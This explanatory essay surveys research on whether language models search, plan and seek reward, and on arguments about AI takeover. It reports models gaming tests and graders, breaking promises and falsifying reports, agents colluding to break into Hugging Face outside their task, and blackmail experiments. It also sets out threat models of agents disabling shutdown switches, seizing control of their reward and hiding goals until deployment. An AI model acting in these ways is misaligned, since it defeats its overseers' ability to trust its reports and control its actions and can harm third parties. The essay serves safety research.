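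The Sokoban agent is therefore the best example here of a network that learned to search. Its design helped, because the network repeats its internal calculation several times before each move. A transformer passes each token through its layers only once, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next one.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives one estimate of what depth allows. It studies depth-first search, a method that follows one path as far as possible and then backs up to try another. In its construction, a transformer with k layers can look ahead

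1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps, which is 5 steps for five layers and 33 for eight. The paper proves that training can find this solution from suitably chosen written examples. This is a result about what is possible, and a model trained on ordinary text may use its layers quite differently.

### Search in written reasoning

A model can also search in writing, because everything it writes becomes part of its input. Suppose it has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once. It might write that 3 × 8 is 24 but leaves two numbers unused, reject that attempt and try a few others. It might then write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), calculate that this equals 24 and stop. The text contains the alternatives, the objective and the comparison. If these determine the answer, the model and its text together are carrying out a search, whether or not the network searches within a single pass.

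Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend this view of reasoning models in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They accept that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of models trained only to predict text, but argue that newer models can learn from their own output by writing down an approach, testing it and correcting their mistakes. They call this simulated reasoning and count it as a real form of reasoning, although they think it is brittle because the models lack common sense and grounding in the world. They also cite a theoretical result that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate steps than when they answer immediately.

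Developers have deliberately trained models to search in this way. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which first learned to imitate the steps that A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, takes to solve a puzzle, and then learned to solve the same kind of puzzle in fewer steps. Another model learned a written format for reflecting on its progress and exploring alternatives, and then improved through reinforcement learning.

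Critics doubt that the text of a reasoning trace is what produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026, describes several experiments on this question:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right answer.
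- Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work as well as readable reasoning.
- A study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of their reasoning steps had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely reduced their scores.

Kambhampati's explanation is that a model retrieves something close to the answer from the many examples it has learned. The trace helps retrieval much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and its particular words matter little. Reinforcement learning might not change this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that it probably gives models little incentive to write faithful traces. When the grader checks only the final answer, a misleading trace earns the same reward as an accurate one.

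The three experiments differ in how strongly they count against search. A search usually includes many dead ends, so many steps should be unnecessary once the model has found a solution. Someone could delete the failed attempts at making 24 without changing the answer, even though the model needed to rule them out. The experiment with swapped traces is stronger evidence against search, because wrong intermediate results should disrupt a real search. The experiment with dots shows that extra tokens can help without any readable content, presumably because they give the network more room to calculate. The network could be using that room to search, but nobody could follow the search by reading the text.

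Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes some earlier criticism of reasoning models to flaws that newer models no longer have. He cites the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question that one of the company's general-purpose reasoning models solved in May 2026, and says the model reasoned much as a person would. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot test which steps mattered. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative results from small open models might not apply to the latest commercial ones.

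*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tests the connection between a trace and a decision more directly. It reconstructs the tree of possible moves that a language model considers in writing, then fits mathematical models to find out how the tree affects the move it chooses. It finds that the planning is short-sighted, whereas human experts owe much of their skill to searching more deeply. A model can therefore write out a real search tree without making full use of it.

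Some of the search may also take place outside the model. Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, note that ordinary software often guides and checks a model's work. The model and software together can then search even if the model never compares two ideas, as with the filter that keeps the most profitable business plans.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

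Behavioural tests can measure how effectively a model pursues an outcome without showing what happens inside it. In 2025 Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a given goal. A low score on a task could mean that the model lacks an ability or that it doesn't use one it has. They therefore tested the component skills separately and used the results to estimate how well the model should do on the whole task.

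Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. When asked for a block's height, it may be able to measure the block several times and average the results. If it measures each block only once when building the tower, the tower will be shorter than the model's abilities allow, and the test counts the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness.

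Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks that required information gathering, mental effort and plan execution. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. The consistency across tasks suggests that the test measures a real property of a model, which developers could track as training changes. But the experimenters set the goals, so the results do not show whether models have goals of their own. The tested models also date from early 2025 and are now well behind the best ones.

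### Planning before and after reinforcement learning

Short-range planning does not require reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues tested base versions of nearly all their models and found both forward and backward planning in them. Gurnee and colleagues report that even very small models trained only on prediction can do the line-break task. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* cites work by Brinkmann and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to find paths through trees and found a circuit in it that works backwards from the goal.

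Training a model to predict text can reward planning because the people who wrote the text had plans. Someone who writes "an" usually has the next word in mind, so a model predicts "an" better if it can guess that word. This is consistent with the argument that pretraining gives a model no reason to steer events, because the model plans only as far as that helps it predict what an author will write.

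Reinforcement learning may add pressure to plan further ahead. In pretraining, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, the training program supplies the correct next token even when the model predicted the wrong one. A model that fails to anticipate "accountant" still receives "an" and can continue normally. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own output, so it has to continue from its own mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly argues that models learn from human text but have to plan within their own text, which differs systematically from human text. It describes the existing evidence of planning as limited and mostly short-term.

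Comparisons between base and finished models only partly support this idea. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning after instruction tuning. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. They attribute the difference mainly to the training data. Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

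Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses. The trained models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the setup, compared with at most 8% for untrained models using the same answer format. Inside the best model, training mainly strengthened representations of information already in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, while representations of threats and winning opportunities remained weak. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board with symbols instead of describing it in words.

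This is evidence that reinforcement learning can raise a score without teaching a model to search, but it is weaker evidence about large models trained on long tasks. Noughts and crosses has few positions, and the reward for each move came from a program that had already worked out the best one, so a model could do well by learning which features of a position go with which move. The agent had much more reason to plan in Sokoban, where it had to find its own solutions over many moves.

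The findings support different senses of "optimising":

| System | Goal-directed behaviour | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | None shown | None shown, though it has an internal board |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Yes, within a line | Candidate words, but no known step that evaluates where they lead |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku breaking lines | Very little | One comparison of lengths |
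| Leela's chess network | Yes | Look-ahead along a line of play |
| The Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes, in the looser sense of comparing possible plans |
| Reasoning models | Yes, to varying degrees | Often visible in text, but the text may not determine the answer |

Even the Sokoban study does not show that its agent meets the strict definition of a mesa-optimiser. The study identified the agent's plans and showed that they guide its moves, but it did not isolate an explicit objective that the agent uses to score those plans. None of these experiments tested for reward-seeking, because none varied what the network could learn about its grader.

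## Whether trained models pursue the reward itself

Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a model a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward-seeking is one possible reason for that behaviour, but neither implies the other. Software that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners exploited the scoring system without any notion of how people meant the game to be played. Conversely, a reward-seeking model whose grader made no mistakes would have no need to cheat, because honest work would score best.

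A model that cheats on a programming test might be seeking reward, trying to make the tests pass, repeating a habit from training or playing a character who cheats. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an unintended solution spoils a test as a measure of ability whether or not the model understood that it was breaking the rules. But the reason for cheating matters for predicting what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

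### Frontier models that cheat on tests

The research group METR tests what AI agents can do in programming and AI research. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several models, above all OpenAI's o3, tried to raise their scores without doing the work. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a calculation run faster. It wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the calculation seemed to take almost no time. In another task, it redefined "equals" so that the scorer's comparison always came out true.

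An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted them to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

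After the model had planned the fake speed-up, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR thinks the scenario would have looked contrived to the model. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

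These answers show that at least some of the cheating wasn't due to ignorance, but they don't reveal the motive. METR asked about the plan after o3 had written it, and a model can recognise that a plan is wrong even if it didn't consider this while planning. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests, so cheating there is evidence of what it had learned in training. It may have been seeking reward, trying to raise the score or repeating a habit. In one task on programming contests, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. A reward-seeking model could do that if it wrongly believed the file existed, but so could a model that had learned to look for answer files whenever it saw a contest problem.

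METR also mentions the possibility that a model treats such tasks as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. That would be closer to playing a character. The runs about helping scientists count against this explanation, but only weakly if the model could tell that the scenario was invented.

Newer models still cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that in June 2026 METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

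### Training that rewards cheating

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) investigated what else a model learns when RL rewards it for cheating on coding tasks. Such training can make a model misbehave on prompts quite unlike those it was trained on. Højmark and colleagues report that this can be partly prevented by inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompts that the cheating is acceptable or even wanted. Training still rewards the same actions, but the model generalises from them differently.

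The persona view explains why a model that learns to edit test files starts misbehaving elsewhere, and why a sentence in the prompt makes a difference. A narrow habit of editing test files would explain neither. The persona view similarly explains why training on insecure code does less harm when the prompts ask for such code. Højmark and colleagues instead propose that a model that learns to cheat comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the real task. On their account, permission to cheat narrows the gap between approval and the task. The effect of the prompt fits either explanation, so it doesn't show whether the model was seeking reward when it cheated.

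The protection may also be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it reappears only when something in the context triggers it.

If a model's cheating comes from its character, giving it an honest character beforehand should reduce the cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They taught it a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally with RL in which another model judged its answers against the constitution. They then ran RL on coding tasks where cheating increased the reward.

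The researchers measured cheating on programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. But they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks whose prompts stated how the answer would be scored, such as a thank-you note that earned points for phrases like "grateful".

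A single motive doesn't easily explain this pattern. A general desire for reward should have been obvious in the thank-you notes, where the prompt included the scoring criteria, and a consistently honest character should have made the models resist cheating on code. A collection of narrower habits fits better, though it is also possible that the constitution never had much influence on coding. Even before the RL that rewarded cheating, models with the constitution cheated about as often as the original on one of the two coding sets.

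Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. Models with the constitution learned to do so, and in 92% of those answers they argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. The constitution affected the models' justifications more than their behaviour. A model's stated reasons may therefore reflect its character more than the cause of its actions.

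### Cheating among teammates

A model can also start cheating without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

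When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's code, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record did.

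These agents had no cheat to copy, so imitation cannot explain the effect. Reward-seeking can explain it, because the agents learned from the sentence what counted. But an agent trying to do what its organisers wanted might also have read the sentence as permission to break the rule, concluding that the organisers did not take it very seriously.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To find out how much the label mattered, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

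A model that cared only about acceptance should have copied far fewer cheats after learning from the label that they led to a penalty, while a model that wanted the tests to pass had less reason to care about the label, because the cheat still showed it how to pass them. But knowing how to cheat did not lead most agents to do it. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no author or label, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 cases out of 60. The agents seem to have responded both to the method and to signs that others approved of it.

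Warnings from honest teammates also affected whether agents cheated. In one experiment, the record showed the work of six teammates without labels, so agents could not tell from it whether the system had accepted a cheat. When the record included one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning doesn't change which code passes the tests, so its effect counts against the idea that passing them was the agents' only aim.

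The tendency to cheat depended heavily on the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. We would expect this if the earlier text had established a character who cheats, although the agent could also have learned from that text what the system accepts. These results are hard to explain if Vaid's experiments merely revealed a lasting goal.

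Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It could have been committed to the rule, or it could have expected graders to reward honesty. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Nearly all the experiments started from a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

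### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

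In each task, an agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. But they had read the research paper describing the test, and they inferred from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject strings obtained in unintended ways. OpenAI used no such scorer, so submitting the strings would have earned full marks. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool this nonexistent scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that this mattered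 more to them than stealing answers.

The agents already had the secret string, so wanting the string alone does not explain their behaviour. Nor does a simple habit of submitting any string they found, because that would have led them to submit it. Their behaviour depended on a belief about the grader, and because that belief was false, how the grader actually worked cannot explain it either. This is some of the best evidence of reward-seeking outside a controlled experiment.

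It still doesn't show that the agents valued reward for its own sake. Their instructions also said that other methods would fail, so satisfying the scorer was part of the task as they understood it. Such a model may not distinguish between wanting to pass and wanting reward. In a transcript OpenAI published, an experimental model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably while reasoning about how to pass.

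Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to get information for the group, a risk that a purely self-interested reward-seeker would avoid. Self-interest partly explains this, since recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. But agents also wrote about helping their peers, and more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. A habit of cooperation, or the character of a loyal teammate, could therefore explain why so many joined an effort that began as an attempt to fool a scorer.

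The investigators did not examine how this behaviour arose in training, so the incident is not direct evidence that RL caused it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analyses often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experimenters can test for reward-seeking more directly by having the grader reward something different from what the user asks for. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of o3 from late in its RL, before any safety training, answered "4".

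*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* varied this set-up. The late version followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released o3. It did so when the hint was labelled as a reward, and increasingly when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". It deciphered a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, and sometimes followed the hint after the prompt said this would be misaligned and unwanted. If the model were just obeying any stray text, it would have treated rewards and costs alike, so it was responding to what the hint meant.

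Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt has a serious weakness, because the model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model decides to side with the user because it thinks graders will reward that, so it looks obedient even though it is seeking reward.

They planted the belief through training instead. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and fine-tuned the model to predict them. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same tasks.

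The two opposed preferences solve a problem the researchers met in early trials. A model that learns only that graders like a certain style may reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. If the documents describe users as preferring the opposite, trying to please users no longer explains why the model adopts the style.

Let R₁ be the rate of some behaviour when the model believes the grader wants it and the other party does not, and R₂ the rate when it believes the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

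log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

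They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its RL, again without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The balance among the other three changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

One task tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished.

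| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

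A fixed habit cannot explain these results, because the task was the same in both conditions. Wanting to finish the task cannot explain them either, because breaking the promise helped finish it equally well whatever the grader liked. A character who simply cheats would have cheated in both conditions. The model could be playing a character who wants to please graders, but that character would be reward-seeking by the researchers' definition. The persona view is therefore compatible with reward-seeking, and RL may have strengthened a reward-seeking character that the model could already play.

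The method also showed a difference between two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL to cheat on coding tasks. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. The larger shift suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something much broader than how to edit test files. The smaller model studied by Khursheed and colleagues had not clearly done so.

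Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing it changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. Someone reading a model's reasoning can miss this influence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts but took actions aimed at them in about 40%.

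The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one RL run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The promise test resembled situations in the documents, and fine-tuning on those documents might also have changed the model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

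### An experiment that could decide

None of the studies above varies the grader, the kind of task and the character together in one model. Researchers could start with a model that cheats when a test is faulty and use planted documents to change its beliefs about what the grader counts. They could then add tasks where the only way to cheat is one the model has never practised, and vary the name and personality that the prompt gives it. The explanations predict different results:

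| Explanation | The model believes the grader ignores the tests | The only way to cheat is unfamiliar | The prompt describes a scrupulous character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | Stops cheating on the tests | Looks for it if it expects a higher score | Still cheats if it expects a higher score |
| Making the tests pass | Still cheats | Looks for it | Still cheats |
| A trained habit | Still cheats | Tries an old trick or does nothing | Still cheats |
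| A character who cheats | Probably still cheats | May look for it | Stops cheating |

Repeating the experiment on the base model and on several versions saved during RL would show which motives the training strengthened. A mixture of motives is likely, so the useful thing to measure would be how much each change affects the rate of cheating.

It would be harder to find out whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid such blatant cheating, because it exposes the model as misaligned. Someone replied that nothing in the model's training up to that point had penalised exposure, and that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over this kind of behaviour. If so, a model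 with a long-term plan could also cheat openly.

An experimenter could try to convince a model that its score will have no further effect on its training or use. A model that values reward for its own sake should still pursue the score, while one that uses reward to protect another goal should stop. But a model with a strong habit of chasing scores would also continue, and the test works only if the model believes the claim about its score. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise planted beliefs and hide the preferences the experiment is meant to reveal.

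## What the distinction means for existential risk

People who fear that AI could end human control mostly worry about machines that are better than people at achieving goals and that pursue goals people don't want. A system that only wrote what some person might have written would pose different dangers. The dispute over imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) therefore affects whether the best-known arguments about AI takeover apply to language models, and which kinds of training governments might have reason to restrict.

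### Why almost any goal could cause conflict

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, protect its goal from changes and gather resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. For example, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, so we can't count on it to share human values. He argued that we can still predict some of its instrumental goals, because staying in operation, improving its abilities and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly any final goal.

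Suppose an agent's project takes ten days, and each day there is a 5% chance that someone switches the agent off. Its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it spends an extra day at the start disabling the switch, its chance rises to 95%. This holds even if the project is harmless and its description never mentions survival. But if the task takes only an hour, the agent already has a 99.8% chance of finishing, and disabling the switch would take far longer than the task. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to disable the switch when its project is long.

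The calculation gives the agent a reason to disable the switch, but other reasons could outweigh it. Office workers with ten-day projects don't usually lock out their managers, because they care about other things and expect to get caught. The danger is greatest when an agent has a long-term aim, can get its way and values nothing else. The argument also depends on the system choosing actions for their consequences. RL on long tasks directly rewards a model for doing that, while pretraining on existing documents does not.

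### Agents that take control of their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a more specific conclusion in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Their example is the magic box whose number reaches an agent as reward through a camera. The agent could explain its past rewards by the number on the box (the distal explanation) or by the number that the camera sees (the proximal explanation). In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through six assumptions:

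1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal explanation.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that at least one plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
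6. A sufficiently advanced agent will usually beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the two explanations, finds that its reward follows the camera, and then tries to control what the camera sees. People would object and switch it off, so its best plan is to stop them. The last two assumptions imply that it can. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a version in which the agent earns reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

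Cohen argues that an agent planning for the distant future would have a use for more resources even with a perfect score, because it can always make its reward a little safer. If more energy would reduce the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent will use it, perhaps to build a defence against comets. In an article for The Decoder, two of the paper's authors conclude that people would then be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, including what they need to grow food. Changing the reward number in its own memory would not be enough either, because someone could notice the change and shut the agent down.

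One interviewer suggested covering the display during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that developers would have to send this message through a physical signal, such as pressing a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Adding enough exceptions might make this explanation so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that could work. Other advanced agents would not help as guards if they also planned for reward, because the strongest could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them.

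Language models fit these assumptions only partly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 formed hypotheses about their grader and spent days testing them, as the first two assumptions would predict, but nothing in the incident showed them planning for reward over years. Cohen also doubted that less advanced agents would cause smaller disasters of this kind, because people shut down agents that visibly misbehave, so misbehaviour is a poor way to earn long-term reward. The July agents attacked another company anyway, so weaker systems may give more warning than the theory suggests, and may also do more damage before anyone builds an agent capable of taking over.

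### Why an imitator might be safe

Cohen is less pessimistic about AI trained only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Better training should make the system more like a person and so less likely to do this, whereas an agent becomes more dangerous as it gets better at maximising a flawed reward.

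Cohen and Hutter then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, which they reconstruct from other writers:

- The Attention Director Argument (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part of it making those decisions would seize resources to improve its predictions.
- The Cartesian Demon Argument (Paul Christiano, 2016) is that a predictor might take seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data, and would then reproduce a harmful "mistake" that they had planned.
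- The Simplicity of Optimality Argument (David Krueger, 2019) is that "achieve this in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler one.
- The Character Destiny Argument (Gwern Branwen, 2022) is that a model might conclude that it is in a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story.
- The Rational Subroutine Argument (Yudkowsky, 2023) is that anything able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that controlling people is useful.
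- The Deceptive Alignment Argument (adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) is that an imitator might contain an agent that behaves well only until training ends.

The Deceptive Alignment Argument supposes that training produces a subagent, a part of the network that has its own goal and controls the output. The subagent knows that training will change it if it writes anything a human wouldn't, so it imitates people faithfully until the company releases the model, then pursues its goal. During training, the model would perform as well as one that only imitates.

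Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent has little reason to believe that it exists on a lasting Earth. In training, its choices affect only a calculation that runs inside the network and ends before the next update. It could predict people very well and still treat its own world as a brief calculation that receives information from outside but never affects anything there.

Their second reply is that the subagent could not protect itself. Some other part of the network has to predict what a human would write, and during training the subagent's only useful function is to approve that part's output. A component that always approved would work just as well, so updates that improve the predictions should gradually remove the subagent or put its parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the network.

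The first reply is more convincing for a base model than for a finished chatbot. A chatbot's training data describes how companies train language models, and post-training teaches the chatbot that it is a language model. The second reply depends on the training objective. In RL, a subagent's plans could earn reward, and updates would then strengthen the subagent instead of gradually removing it. Cohen and Hutter point out that none of the motivating examples in the original paper by Hubinger and colleagues are imitators.

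They also give two replies to the Rational Subroutine Argument. First, an imitator only needs to reproduce human planning, which is often a bit lazy and wouldn't use every resource in the universe to make sure of success. Second, a planner only produces a plan. If a network works out which keystrokes would send the emails and payments needed to get some computers manufactured, no factory receives an order until something presses those keys.

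A reader of Cohen and Hutter objected to the simple argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, the reader argued, and this tells us little about what people would do if they could. The reader would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people were willing to take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent. If that is right, imitators are safe mainly because they are weak, and making them more powerful would remove that protection. Another reader replied that most people stop seeking wealth and power long before they have that much, and that hardly anyone who did gain control would want humanity to die out. This reply is somewhat reassuring about the risk of extinction, but less so about the risk of tyranny.

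### Imitators with tools

When a language model runs as an agent, software carries out the plans the model writes. The Rational Subroutine Argument as originally stated still fails, because those plans imitate people's plans. But an imitated plan can be harmful, since people make harmful plans too.

Cohen and Hutter answer the Character Destiny Argument by comparing the model to a novelist. A novelist writing about a superintelligent AI does not know how to take over the world, so the character's plan would not work even if a program sent its messages over the real internet. This is a good reply about world takeover, but it does not apply to blackmail, fraud or ransomware, which human authors understand well and criminals carry out regularly. The models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments may only have been continuing a thriller, but if their emails had been real, the threats would still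 have reached the victim.

The number of copies also affects the risk. If an imitator did something destructive in one session out of every million, and a company ran 100 million sessions a day, this would happen about 100 times a day. The fact that no single person has ever conquered the world is also little evidence of what a million copies of a skilled person could do working day and night, especially if they cooperated. The reader who defended the paper expects many different imitators to keep one another in check, as people do. That is plausible if companies build them in different ways, but less so if most of them are copies of a few models.

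An imitator can also become part of an optimising system, for example when a filter keeps only a base model's most profitable business plans. Showing that a model was a pure imitator would therefore be important, but it would still be necessary to examine what the model was connected to.

### Unintended goals from both kinds of training

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, believes imitation is itself one source of the danger. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers create by putting a model in a loop that keeps it acting until a task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. According to LawZero, implicit agency begins to form in pretraining, because the text comes from people who have goals and mostly don't want to die, and reinforcement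 learning then strengthens it.

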